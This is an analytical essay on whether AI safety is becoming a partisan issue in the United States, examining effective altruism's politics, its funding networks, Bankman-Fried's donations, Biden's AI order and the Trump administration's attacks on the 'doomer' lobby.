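# Whether AI safety becomes a partisan issue, and how political audiences receive effective altruism

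## Effective altruism, AI safety and what makes an issue partisan

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and acts on it. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm that could follow if people lost control of it. It does not include content moderation, which is the policing of what users post or what a chatbot may answer. EA and AI safety share donors, staff and a reputation. That reputation has become political in the United States, and the worry is that concern about catastrophic AI risk will become a Democratic cause that Republicans oppose almost by reflex. How much EA has to do with this depends first on what the movement is.

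### From Oxford to the AI companies

Much of the moral argument comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that they should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. Singer argued that a child starving in another country has just as strong a claim on their money, because distance makes no moral difference. In 2009 two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 their circle chose the name "effective altruism".

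The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, describes effective altruism as both a research field and a practical movement. Some people look for the most pressing problems and the best remedies, and others act on what they find. The premise is that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others for the same money.

Effective altruists usually compare causes by how large the problem is, whether extra effort would help, and how few people already work on it. Malaria does well on these tests and, more surprisingly, so did AI. If a future system could kill or permanently overpower humanity, the problem is enormous, and fifteen years ago hardly anyone worked on it, so each extra researcher or dollar mattered a lot. Longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most urgent moral tasks, strengthened the case, since extinction would also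 prevent all later generations from existing. The Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers studied such questions, had been at Oxford since 2005, according to a Rethink Charity report on where the movement's members live.

The movement's money and people also moved towards AI. Yáñez-Richards, writing for the Spanish news agency EFE in September 2026, names two large backers of the movement: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gave through the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. EA donors helped finance the start of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and supported research at OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders had ties to the movement. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation within the movement, has put AI policy and governance at the top of its list of careers. In the 2024 EA Survey,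 42.4% of highly engaged respondents said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, compared with 11.7% of less engaged respondents.

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. By 2024, AI had caught up. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, report that about 70% of respondents rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health; 35% put AI risks in the very top category and 30% put global health there. Biosecurity (mostly pandemic prevention) and animal welfare came next.

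These figures also show that effective altruism and AI safety are not the same thing. It is not unusual for a member to buy bed nets and find talk of AI slightly embarrassing. Nearly two-thirds of respondents did not call AI a top priority, and opinion on longtermism split into two camps. Less engaged members, on average, wanted 45.8% of the movement's resources to go to people in the near term and 29.7% to longtermist causes, while highly engaged members preferred 29.6% and 38.9%.

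Many people worry about AI safety without being effective altruists, though nobody has a good count of them. In 2024, the software company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems do what people intend) separately from the broader EA community. People can also worry about AI without accepting any EA premise. A parent who expects dangerous systems within ten years has reason enough to want them made safe, even if that parent cares about nobody outside the family. One reader made a similar point to Pedersen and Moss, asking why anyone would classify AI under longtermism at all. They agreed that the question was reasonable, but the two do go together within the movement. Respondents who rated AI highly assigned almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes.

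### What outsiders associate with the movement

Effective altruists are associated with utilitarian ethics, equal concern for foreigners and compatriots, and frankness about unconventional private lives, and these associations affect how political audiences receive them. Some have much more standing within the movement than others. The movement's closest thing to an official text is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core principles*, which the charity presents as provisional. It lists scope sensitivity (helping many matters more than helping a few), impartiality, a "scout mindset" (trying to see what is true instead of defending a position) and recognition of trade-offs.

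Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. It has two parts, and a person can accept either without the other. One, impartial beneficence, counts everyone's welfare equally, near or far. The other, instrumental harm, permits harming some people to help more. Impartial beneficence is among the main ideas in EA's official principles, but instrumental harm is missing from them, and people in the movement who explain EA expressly reject the idea that the ends justify the means. Members are far more utilitarian than the principles require. In the 2019 EA Survey, reported by Rethink Charity, 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and mostly with its utilitarian branch. The sample was 2,513 people who accepted the movement's basic ideas and would call themselves effective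 altruists at least loosely.

There is less room for argument about cosmopolitanism, the view that moral concern should not stop at national borders. The Centre for Effective Altruism commits itself to helping those most in need without favouring people who resemble its members or "live near us in space or time". A contributor to the forum discussion *What do you view as core EA principles?* wrote that beings with whom the contributor has no connection matter no less than "friends, family, or countrymen". Hostile readers tend to miss that the official wording covers only the resources that people choose to devote to altruism. Someone could spend nine-tenths of their income on home, children and town and send the last tenth to strangers abroad without breaking any principle, though this may not reassure a nationalist.

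Openness about unconventional private lives means being willing to speak publicly about, for example, having several partners with everyone's consent or sharing a house with colleagues. This openness is part of the social world around effective altruism and is unrelated to the movement's principles. The EA Survey gives little help in judging how common it is, because the 2024 demographic results cover diet (25.5% of respondents were vegan and 20.3% vegetarian) but not relationships or households. The principles don't require irreligion either, but in 2019, 86% of respondents described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious.

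### The politics of the members

The latest EA Survey to report politics is the 2024 round, which had 2,078 respondents. Seventy per cent identified as left or centre-left, 11.9% as centre, 7.3% as libertarian, and 4.5% as right or centre-right. Respondents could also choose "other" or not answer. People volunteer to take the survey, the less engaged probably answer less often, and nobody knows the true make-up of the movement. But the left outnumbers the right by about fifteen to one among respondents, and no plausible correction for sampling bias would make the two equal.

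For comparison, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024), a poll of 3,288 adult American citizens, found 26% on the left to some degree, 24% in the centre and 34% on the right. The two scales differ (YouGov offered "far left" and "far right" and had no libertarian option), and many effective altruists live outside the United States. But the difference is no smaller among Americans alone. In an earlier round of the EA Survey, 77% of American respondents leaned left and 2.1% leaned right. Youth and education explain only a little of this difference. Around 34% of Americans aged 18 to 29 call themselves liberal and 23% conservative, and among those with postgraduate degrees the figures are 36% and 27%.

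The left's share has fallen somewhat, from 76.6% in 2022. Responses that the survey team could match across both rounds suggest that this was because some leftists moved towards the centre, rather than because they left after the scandals of those years. Of 228 matched respondents who had called themselves left in 2022, 61 had moved to centre-left by 2024. People on the left were no more likely than centrists to disappear from the sample. People right of centre may have been, since 67 of 79 did not reappear, compared with about three-quarters of everyone else on the left–right scale. But 79 is a small number, and some of the missing people may have skipped the survey or used a different email address.

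The label "left" may also mislead American readers about what effective altruists want. Members who write about the movement's politics say that effective altruists tend to favor carbon taxes, free trade, looser zoning and cash welfare, and to dislike slogans, mass protest and partisan fighting. Many like the economist Robin Hanson's advice to "pull the rope sideways", which means pushing for policies on which the two parties have not yet taken sides. For years AI policy looked like an ideal issue for this approach.

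### Two kinds of partisanship and one measure

The EA Forum is effective altruism's main discussion site. Its topic page *Political polarization* defines polarisation as growing ideological and emotional division between political groups, and warns that it could restrict research and advocacy on AI alignment. The definition does not distinguish politicians from voters, a difference that matters a great deal for AI.

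Elite partisanship means that the two parties' politicians and spokesmen take opposite sides on an issue, while mass partisanship means that their voters hold clearly different opinions on it. Either can exist without the other. For example, senators may argue for years about a subject their voters have never thought about. Elite cues usually link the two. These are signals from trusted politicians or commentators that voters use to form opinions. Voters have to notice the cues, so salience also matters, meaning how much attention an issue gets and how much it affects people's votes. When salience is low, a president's denunciation may reach few of his own supporters.

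The partisan gap is the share of Democrats who take a position minus the share of Republicans who take it, in percentage points. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favour a law requiring safety tests for advanced AI, the gap is 60 − 45 = 15 points. The gap is negative when the share is larger among Republicans.

The same arithmetic works for roll-call votes, which record how each legislator voted. If 90% of a chamber's Democrats and 70% of its Republicans vote for a bill, the gap is 20 points. The simplest way to see whether an issue is partisan among voters, legislators or both is to compare the gaps in the two groups, provided that the questions are similar.

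A gap measured by a poll is subject to sampling error. With 500 respondents from each party, the 15-point gap in the example would have a margin of error of about six points either way. A complete roll call has no sampling error, but party leaders choose which bills reach a vote, and a single bill may combine AI with many other subjects. The gap also doesn't show whether a majority of each party supports the law. Support of 95% and 80% produces the same gap as 60% and 45%, but both parties have majorities in favor in the first case and only one does in the second. Nor does the gap show how divided each party is. In the 60–45 example, two-fifths of Democrats do not support the law and nearly half of Republicans do.

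### Four explanations

Some blame the movement's own choices. Effective altruists recruited overwhelmingly from the left and argued in terms of global welfare, and their most visible donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave publicly to Democrats before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. On this view, AI safety could have appealed to both sides, but its advocates carelessly tied it to one. If this is right, the damage should be worst among people who know something about effective altruism, and conservatives should be more receptive to messengers without the label.

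Critics of the movement argue, more harshly, that AI safety is an effective altruist lobby, in which a few rich donors pay for the research, the advocacy groups and the staff who then press governments to restrict everyone else. The Trump administration took up this argument in its attacks of September 2026. On this view, Republicans are hostile to a faction's programme, and a more polite approach would not change that. The donors do fund this work, so the dispute is over what the funding proves. Donors can build a lobby around a real danger, and voters can fear AI without any contact with the people those donors fund.

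AI safety may become partisan mainly because parties compete by taking opposite sides, with the effective altruism movement's conduct and funding mattering little. Once a president or leading candidate takes a position on AI, allies support it, opponents find reasons to disagree, and voters follow their party's politicians. If this explanation is right, politicians should divide before their supporters do, and the gap between the parties could close or reverse when their leaders switch sides. Effective altruism would be a convenient label for attacking opponents, but another label would have worked too.

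The remaining possibility is that the important divide is within each party. The Republican coalition includes both accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly with few legal limits, and populists, who distrust the technology companies. Democrats also include both supporters and critics of the industry. Yáñez-Richards describes the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft trying to win over the general public against a growing populist backlash, which need not be confined to one party. Preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject, could split both parties. For example, a Republican governor who has signed an AI law has reason to defend it against a Republican White House. A small gap between the parties, with a large minority in each, would be a sign of such a divide.

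## The view that the movement's own choices tied AI safety to the left

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks people in AI safety did much of the political damage themselves. He wrote in 2026 that a more principled commitment to the truth a decade earlier might have kept people in AI governance (work on the laws and institutions that control AI) from siding with the Democrats and putting off Trump's supporters. He thinks standard EA views are now a bigger liability with the Trump administration than his own controversial opinions. Ngo calls himself right-wing in the MAGA sense, so he isn't neutral, but he has kept arguing about AI risk while others on the right decided that beating China mattered more.

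In *What just happened?* (2026), his retrospective on AI alignment, Ngo blames an older habit of deferring to whoever already has prestige. His main example, which doesn't involve political parties, is Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group outside academia, and discounted it largely because MIRI had no impressive endorsements. He began to fund the subject once prestigious people took it up. Even then, MIRI's first grant, in 2016, was only $500,000. The next year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. Another post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, quotes Ngo's list of the field's mistakes, which includes giving up clear thinking about politics in order to conform, much as people had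 earlier conformed to machine-learning researchers' way of thinking.

The grants are decent evidence that funders deferred to prestige, but they are little evidence of a tie to Democrats, since OpenAI in 2017 was not a party institution. To connect prestige with Democrats, Ngo must also claim that the people with prestige in Washington were mostly liberals. That is plausible for universities and think tanks, but the grants don't establish it.

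Ngo also thinks the policies suited one side. Before the 2024 election he told an audience of effective altruists that some people fear AI will bring anarchy, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a bioweapon, and want central control. Others, he said, fear that a few officials or companies will use AI to dominate everyone else, and want power spread widely. He associated the first fear with Democrats and East Coast elites and the second with Republicans and Silicon Valley, and he guessed that most of his listeners leaned towards the first. If so, their proposals would have sounded Democratic even without any mention of an election. One reader objected that the American left also fears concentrated power, which is why it wants to break up large technology companies. Ngo agreed about corporate power but doubted that people inside the governing establishment would resist the growth of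 the state.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who has taken the case for AI safety to conservatives, argues that a left-leaning movement neglected and insulted them. Liberal members have noticed some of this too. One advised colleagues to stop assuming that everyone in the audience votes Democratic and to drop the jokes about Trump. The member also advised against promising to engage with all opponents except "incredibly dumb" ones such as creationists, because many conservatives have creationist parents, and suggested not holding every event on a Sunday morning. A reader replied that effective altruists were more open to conservative ideas than any other academic, activist or Silicon Valley circle the reader knew, but looked down on conservative culture, including guns, big trucks, fundamentalist Christianity and suburban family life. These are personal impressions, and nobody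 seems to have measured how common such behavior is.

### The argument against a second cause

A writer on LessWrong blames advocates for speaking out on unrelated political issues. (LessWrong is the main discussion site of the rationalists, a community devoted to better reasoning that overlaps heavily with effective altruism and AI safety.) The writer compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, founds an institute and raises money, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder how real the threat is if she has time for other issues, and they will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

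The writer wants advocates to take the political positions that AI safety requires and no others. Advocates can't stay out of politics, because they are asking governments to license AI developers and sign treaties. But on this view, every opinion they voice about immigration, feminism or the Middle East drives away some people who might have agreed with them about AI, and this hurts the whole movement. The writer thinks such opinions did serious harm to climate campaigners.

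*Strong bipartisan leadership for resistance to Trump*, also on LessWrong, is an example of the temptation. Its author, who normally works on the rationalist and existential-risk community, hoped to find a Democratic-leaning leader and a Republican deputy who could resist Trump and later run for president and vice-president. The proposal is bipartisan on its face, but a Trump supporter who came across it would still see someone from the AI safety world organising against Trump.

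Some readers thought the advice was backwards. One argued that AI safety people had already been too averse to the left, and that fewer of them would have gone to work for the companies now racing to build AI if they had shared the left's distrust of the profit motive. The writer answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which would make them odd allies for people who fear it will work too well. Both were generalising, though, and readers named prominent leftists who do worry about extinction, including Bernie Sanders.

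Ngo and the writer disagree about the remedy. Ngo posts about immigration and race, and he defends this by arguing that the future of AI is closely tied to the failures of modern institutions, so people who can't discuss those failures honestly will misjudge AI too. By the second-cause rule, he is making the same mistake as people who mix AI safety with left-wing causes, but from the right.

These arguments form a causal chain. Left-leaning members outnumber right-leaning ones by about fifteen to one in the EA Survey, and their politics influence whom they hire, whom they choose as allies and how they talk. The movement's first policies then come from a Democratic administration, and Republicans reject them for that reason.

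### The job offer at Resolution

Ngo's account of a single case in 2026 bears on the hiring part of the chain. Resolution, an alignment research organisation formerly called Sequent, offered him a job as a staff research scientist working on agent foundations, the search for a general theory of how goal-directed systems reason. Soon after he signed, he told Jesse Hoogland, one of three people at Resolution who had spoken to him about the job, that he ran a politics curriculum. He suggested running its next round before he started, so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. The topics included racial differences in IQ, the "feminization" of academia and anti-white racism, alongside material with no obvious partisan leaning, such as essays on beliefs as emotional strategies. Resolution withdrew the offer.

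According to Ngo, Resolution feared that hiring someone with his public opinions so early would make it harder to recruit other researchers. He says Geoffrey Irving, another of the three, worried more about Ngo's tweets than about the curriculum. Irving was keen to hire academics who were new to alignment and thought the tweets might keep them away. Ngo didn't get the impression that any particular candidate had said they would stay away. Irving also told him that equivalent left-wing posts would have led to the same decision.

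Ngo gave Resolution credit for making the offer when it already had some idea that he was controversial. But he thought it had failed to defend free inquiry, and that younger and poorer researchers would learn to keep quiet. He had also told Resolution that having a right-winger on staff would probably help it politically, though he didn't think this should weigh much in the decision.

LessWrong commenters disagreed about almost all of this. One found some of Ngo's attitudes distasteful, citing posts Ngo had shared from an account that celebrates deportations, and thought Resolution was right to worry about how employees and others would see him. Ngo answered that he had shared only one of the account's posts and that doing so did not amount to endorsing the account. He agreed that its posts were distasteful but declined to call them reprehensible. Others thought the thread Irving had cited,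 a discussion of nationhood, was quite tame. One commenter said an organisation that couldn't talk to people like Ngo was writing off half of America, and another pointed out that talking to a person is different from hiring him.

Another commenter denied that Ngo could represent the average Republican voter. The commenter wrote that rationalists have heard the arguments about race and IQ for years, and that an organisation that wanted the conservative views it lacked would hire religious conservatives or populists like Steve Bannon. This seriously weakens the idea that hiring Ngo would have won political goodwill, because a devout Republican senator might not regard him as an ally.

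The episode suggests how an organisation can lean left without anyone meaning to exclude conservatives. A commenter guessed that Resolution recruits almost entirely from career AI people, who are mostly left-wing, and that it was giving up at most a tenth of its potential recruits. It may well make sense for a single employer to avoid upsetting the other nine-tenths, but if every employer reasons this way, the field stays on the left and its few conservatives keep their politics to themselves. One member of the movement said that several conservatives they knew had left because nobody took their opinions seriously.

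But outsiders don't always see a left-wing community. In *jenn's shortform*, jenn suggested that the rationalists had become right-wing. A commenter replied that the share of liberals in LessWrong's surveys looked steady over the years, and thought rationalists had come to look more right-wing than they were because they spent a while arguing against "wokeness". jenn conceded that the original phrase was a strong overstatement.

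The left hasn't always welcomed effective altruists either. One member who listed political attacks on the movement found more from the left than from the right. Those from the left included complaints that the movement wouldn't oppose capitalism and a protest by disability activists at an event at the University of Victoria. A critic pointed out that the number of attacks doesn't measure how much harm they did. Someone who promoted effective altruism in a school met more resistance from socialist students than from conservative ones, and thought (with 60% confidence) that the conservatives gave more generously. So the members' politics did not make the movement part of the organised left. But a Republican politician may not know or care about this, especially if the best-known effective altruist is also one of the Democrats' largest donors.

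### Bankman-Fried's money

Sam Bankman-Fried spent about $5 million to help Joe Biden win in 2020. Campaign-finance records show that he gave about $40 million in his own name in the 2021–22 election cycle, nearly all of it to Democrats and allied groups, with a few hundred thousand dollars going to Republicans. George Soros was the only Democratic donor who gave more.

Those records leave out a good deal. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, gave about $24 million to Republicans in the same cycle. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Bankman-Fried told an interviewer that he had given about equally to both parties, but had kept his Republican donations secret because reporters would have been furious. Public filings can't confirm an equal split, but federal prosecutors alleged that he had used colleagues as straw donors, people who give someone else's money under their own names, and that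 customers' deposits had paid for donations to both parties. Salame pleaded guilty to a campaign-finance conspiracy in 2023.

If even part of this is right, effective altruism got a partisan reputation from money that was much less partisan than it looked. Politicians saw a famous effective altruist give a fortune to Democrats, while the Republican half was given in another man's name. That fits the view that the movement's visible choices gave it this reputation. But Bankman-Fried also had a business reason to court politicians, since Congress was considering how to regulate cryptocurrency, and very little of his political spending concerned AI.

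The clearest case of the movement supplying both a candidate and money was in Oregon. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran for a new U.S. House seat, mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to support him. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates. House Majority PAC, which works to elect House Democrats, added about $1 million. Flynn finished second, with roughly half as many votes as the winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas.

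Flynn's race shows that some effective altruists sought a seat in Congress through a Democratic primary. It is poor evidence that they alienated Republicans, because the people it angered were Democrats. Flynn's rivals jointly protested that their own party's allies were helping a newcomer backed by a billionaire. If the campaign damaged AI safety's standing, much of the damage was probably on the left.

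### The Biden order

The best evidence for the last part of the chain is the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to notify the government and share the results of its safety tests. These included red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. But the order also directed agencies to act on discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and the immigration of skilled workers.

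Republicans quickly attacked Biden's executive order on AI. Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it on his first day back in office and to stop anyone from using AI to censor Americans. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal it, arguing that it held back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit of world leaders in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

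An advocate from the Center for AI Policy, a group that drafted safety legislation, thinks the field's own choices tied AI safety to the left. Between 2022 and 2024, the advocate urged colleagues to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. They instead backed an executive order, which has no sponsors, and so bypassed the Republicans in Congress. They gained little, because a company could still release a model after reporting that it seemed dangerous. Real protection required later laws, and the order made it harder to win Republican votes for them. Someone who had welcomed the order replied that Congress seemed unlikely to act soon, and that a company required to report bad test results has a strong reason to improve them.

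The advocate has a point about the order's limits, but two facts weaken the claim that it failed because of who had asked for it. First, Trump revoked nearly 80 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day, most of which had nothing to do with AI or effective altruism, so more tact from AI researchers probably would not have saved this one. Second, the Republicans' stated complaints were about the order's contents. They objected to censorship, left-wing ideology and the burden on innovation, and some, such as Representative Nancy Mace, objected specifically to making companies report on their models and share test results. The complaint about ideology partly supports the argument against combining AI safety with a second cause, since revoking the order removed both the safety tests and the provisions on discrimination. But the White House combined them for its own reasons, and an order containing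 only the tests would still have had Republican opponents.

Some of Biden's AI policy survived under Trump. Biden's Commerce Department had created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and Trump's kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Republicans apparently found the word "safety" harder to accept than voluntary testing.

### Working with whoever governs

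One defence is that advocates had no choice. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, public alarm about AI followed in 2023, and Biden was president until January 2025. Anyone who wanted the federal government to act in those two years had to ask his administration. In Britain, where the Conservatives were in power, many of the same people and organisations worked with Rishi Sunak's government, which hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023 and set up its own AI safety institute. This suggests that they were not seeking out the left in particular.

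This explains why advocates worked with Democrats but not why they did so little with Republicans. Republicans controlled the House from January 2023, and advocates were free to brief both Biden's officials and Republican staff, as some did. The Center for AI Policy's advocate reported that even in 2025 Republican staffers weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. If that is typical, more such meetings would have taken little effort and might have helped.

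Republicans have also backed safety measures since then. Some Republicans in Congress supported protections for AI whistleblowers in 2025. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte joined Democrat Lori Trahan on the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis have voiced serious worries about AI. One commenter who disagreed with Ngo cited the FRONTIER Act to argue that AI safety is in a reasonably good position and that nearly every faction, including MAGA, can support such a bill.

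Ngo could reply that these Republicans came round despite the movement and would have done so sooner without it, though this can't be tested. But if the association with Democrats had been as damaging as he suggests, Republican offices should have been reluctant to engage with the subject at all, and several were not. The staffers whom the Center for AI Policy's advocate met in 2025 gave a more ordinary reason for holding back: they were waiting to learn the Trump administration's official position.

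## The view that AI safety is an effective altruist lobby

David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made his AI and crypto czar in 2025, thinks AI safety is the lobby of a small network of effective altruist donors. He also thinks Americans fear AI largely because of those donors' money.

Sacks calls the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In a November 2025 post on X, he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. She has documented hundreds that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, as Roytburg reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025). She traces much of their money to four donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She thinks the movement is top-down and has no real grass roots.

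Weiss-Blatt's complaint is that a journalist who quotes a think tank, a university lab and a nonprofit may seem to have three independent sources when one foundation funds all of them. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she asks reporters to tell readers who is giving a warning, what ideas lie behind it and who funds it. She doesn't ask them to denounce the people they quote. She also points out that insiders boast of their influence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in November 2024 that the site's ideas had strongly influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies.

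Critics also suspect that safety rules serve established AI companies. Much of the cost of following such rules is the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, for example, a start-up might close, while a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice. An established company could therefore welcome regulation because it keeps rivals out, a form of what economists call regulatory capture. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports the accusation that the safety movement promotes rules that will favour the company. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance suggested in his Paris speech of February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors.

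Critics also say the rules would help China. Sacks argues that tougher regulation could handicap American companies while Chinese ones carry on, Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Fortune (2025), covering the launch of Trump's AI plan, reported that Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, were both pushing for speed and scale.

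Yáñez-Richards quotes Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer and a Trump ally, comparing AI safety with Marxism-Leninism. Sankar wrote that the old revolutionaries claimed special knowledge of where history was bound to go, much as the new ones claim it of humanity's probable future, and that both conclude an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. This is an objection of principle, so a full list of donations wouldn't settle it. But regulators of aircraft and medicines also restrict people based on experts' estimates, so Sankar needs a reason to trust estimates about AI less. There may well be one, since experts have no records of past AI catastrophes to work from.

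### Counting the billion

Sacks's post emphasised a figure of $1 billion. According to Weiss-Blatt, the four donors have together put more than that into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy is "by far" the largest source. Roytburg gives no years for the figure. Weiss-Blatt gave a more precise count earlier, in Techdirt's *2023*, an article about that year's "AI panic". Drawing on public grant data, she wrote that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on the subject since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy and the rest from smaller funds, including one that belonged to FTX.

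So the total doubled in about two years, possibly because of a single gift. In 2021 Buterin gave more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He is among the donors in the 2025 account but not in the 2023 one. Roytburg doesn't break the figure down, so this is only a guess, but Buterin's gift may make up about half of the billion.

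The donors also funded work other than persuasion. Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of technical research, and in 2017 it gave a grant to OpenAI, which a campaign against the AI industry would be unlikely to do.

The list of donors also needs correcting. Bankman-Fried's money stopped when FTX collapsed, three years before Sacks's post. The list also omits Elon Musk, who later worked for Trump and was plainly an important donor to the Future of Life Institute. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article credits him with nearly 90% of the institute's funds, though that can't be true of any period that includes the cryptocurrency gift. The institute organised the best-known call to slow AI development, the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

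The New York Post has published a different number, $611 million. That sum mixes gifts to political candidates, 99.8% of them Democrats, with money for AI safety organisations and for "dark money" groups, which don't have to name their donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* objects that the Bull Moose Project, which seems to be the source of the figure, shares an address and financial ties with an institute that Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Weiss-Blatt makes the same kind of objection to AI safety groups, and it is just as relevant here.

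Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's foundation, thinks AI safety has too little money. It compares the field with work on climate change, to which philanthropists gave about $9–15 billion in 2023 alone, and names two other AI safety funds that operate independently. The comparison is fair on size, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt's objection that so much of the money comes from so few people. Steven Pinker, who once admired effective altruism, objects instead that the half-billion could have saved 100,000 lives from malaria, at $5,000 a life. His argument is strong if the danger from AI is negligible, but that is disputed.

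The evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is mixed. Donors with shares in Anthropic would gain from rules that hurt its rivals, but they would lose from the slowdown that many safety groups want. This conflict of interest is growing. TNW notes that new safety money comes from the same handful of AI companies, whether through founders, employees or corporate budgets. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* includes an estimate that the planned public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. People who depend on that money might be lenient toward the industry, which is the opposite of what Sacks fears.

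The strength of the capture argument also depends on the details of the rules. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so if anything it gives start-ups a small advantage. The argument is stronger against licensing, which would require every developer of a powerful model to get the government's permission, and against rules that developers of freely downloadable models could never meet. The worry about China is serious no matter how many billionaires fund the other side, because a country that slows down alone may fall behind.

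### Fellows and grants in Washington

The critics' best evidence came from Politico, which reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding, through the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service, AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Ethics specialists objected to a private funder's fellows helping to draft laws that might affect companies close to that funder. Supporters replied that Congress has few people who understand the technology.

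Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes Politico's findings on RAND, an influential think tank. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to research risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny was a leading figure among effective altruists and had overseen policy on technology and national security at Biden's National Security Council. That September he joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but he left it in December.

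This network was real, and Politico was right to describe it. But Politico also reported, in December 2023, that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. A senator's staff could therefore include fellows paid by either side of the argument. That is a good reason to publish who pays every fellow, and perhaps for Congress to hire its own experts.

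*DC vs. Silicon Valley* contains more troubling testimony from an AI and biosecurity researcher in Washington, who said that repetition alone was pushing lawmakers towards a focus on existential risk, and that everyone had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding. One unnamed person can't speak for a field, but if experts keep their doubts quiet because a foundation might stop paying them, agreement among the people it funds is weaker evidence than it seems.

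Critics extend the charge to journalism. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from the partisan newsletter The Dossier, attacks the Tarbell Center, which funds reporting on AI, for paying journalists an average of more than $7,600 an article. The newsletter attributes the figure to Tarbell's own public accounts. The figure shows that grants pay for some of the coverage, but testing whether they also make it gloomier would require comparing those stories with unfunded ones from the same newsrooms. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, some Trump allies even suspect Humans First, a conservative group, of being a front.

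### Whether the money explains the fear

Sacks cited a survey as evidence that the propaganda had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI would do more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Including more countries makes this evidence much weaker. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, which has the same two figures, lists Indonesia at 80%, Thailand at 77%, Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. An explanation based on Moskovitz's grants would also have to account for the Dutch being less optimistic than Americans. Broader attitudes probably matter more, such as how much people expect new technology to improve their lives.

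The public's fears about AI also seem to fit Sacks's theory poorly. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's concerns are cheating, bias and job loss, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". Weiss-Blatt's half-billion figure counted only money for existential risk and left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. If Adelstein is right about what people fear, that money mostly paid for warnings about something else. Years of talk about extinction may still have made the public uneasy about AI in general, but that is a weaker claim than a plot to manufacture public opinion.

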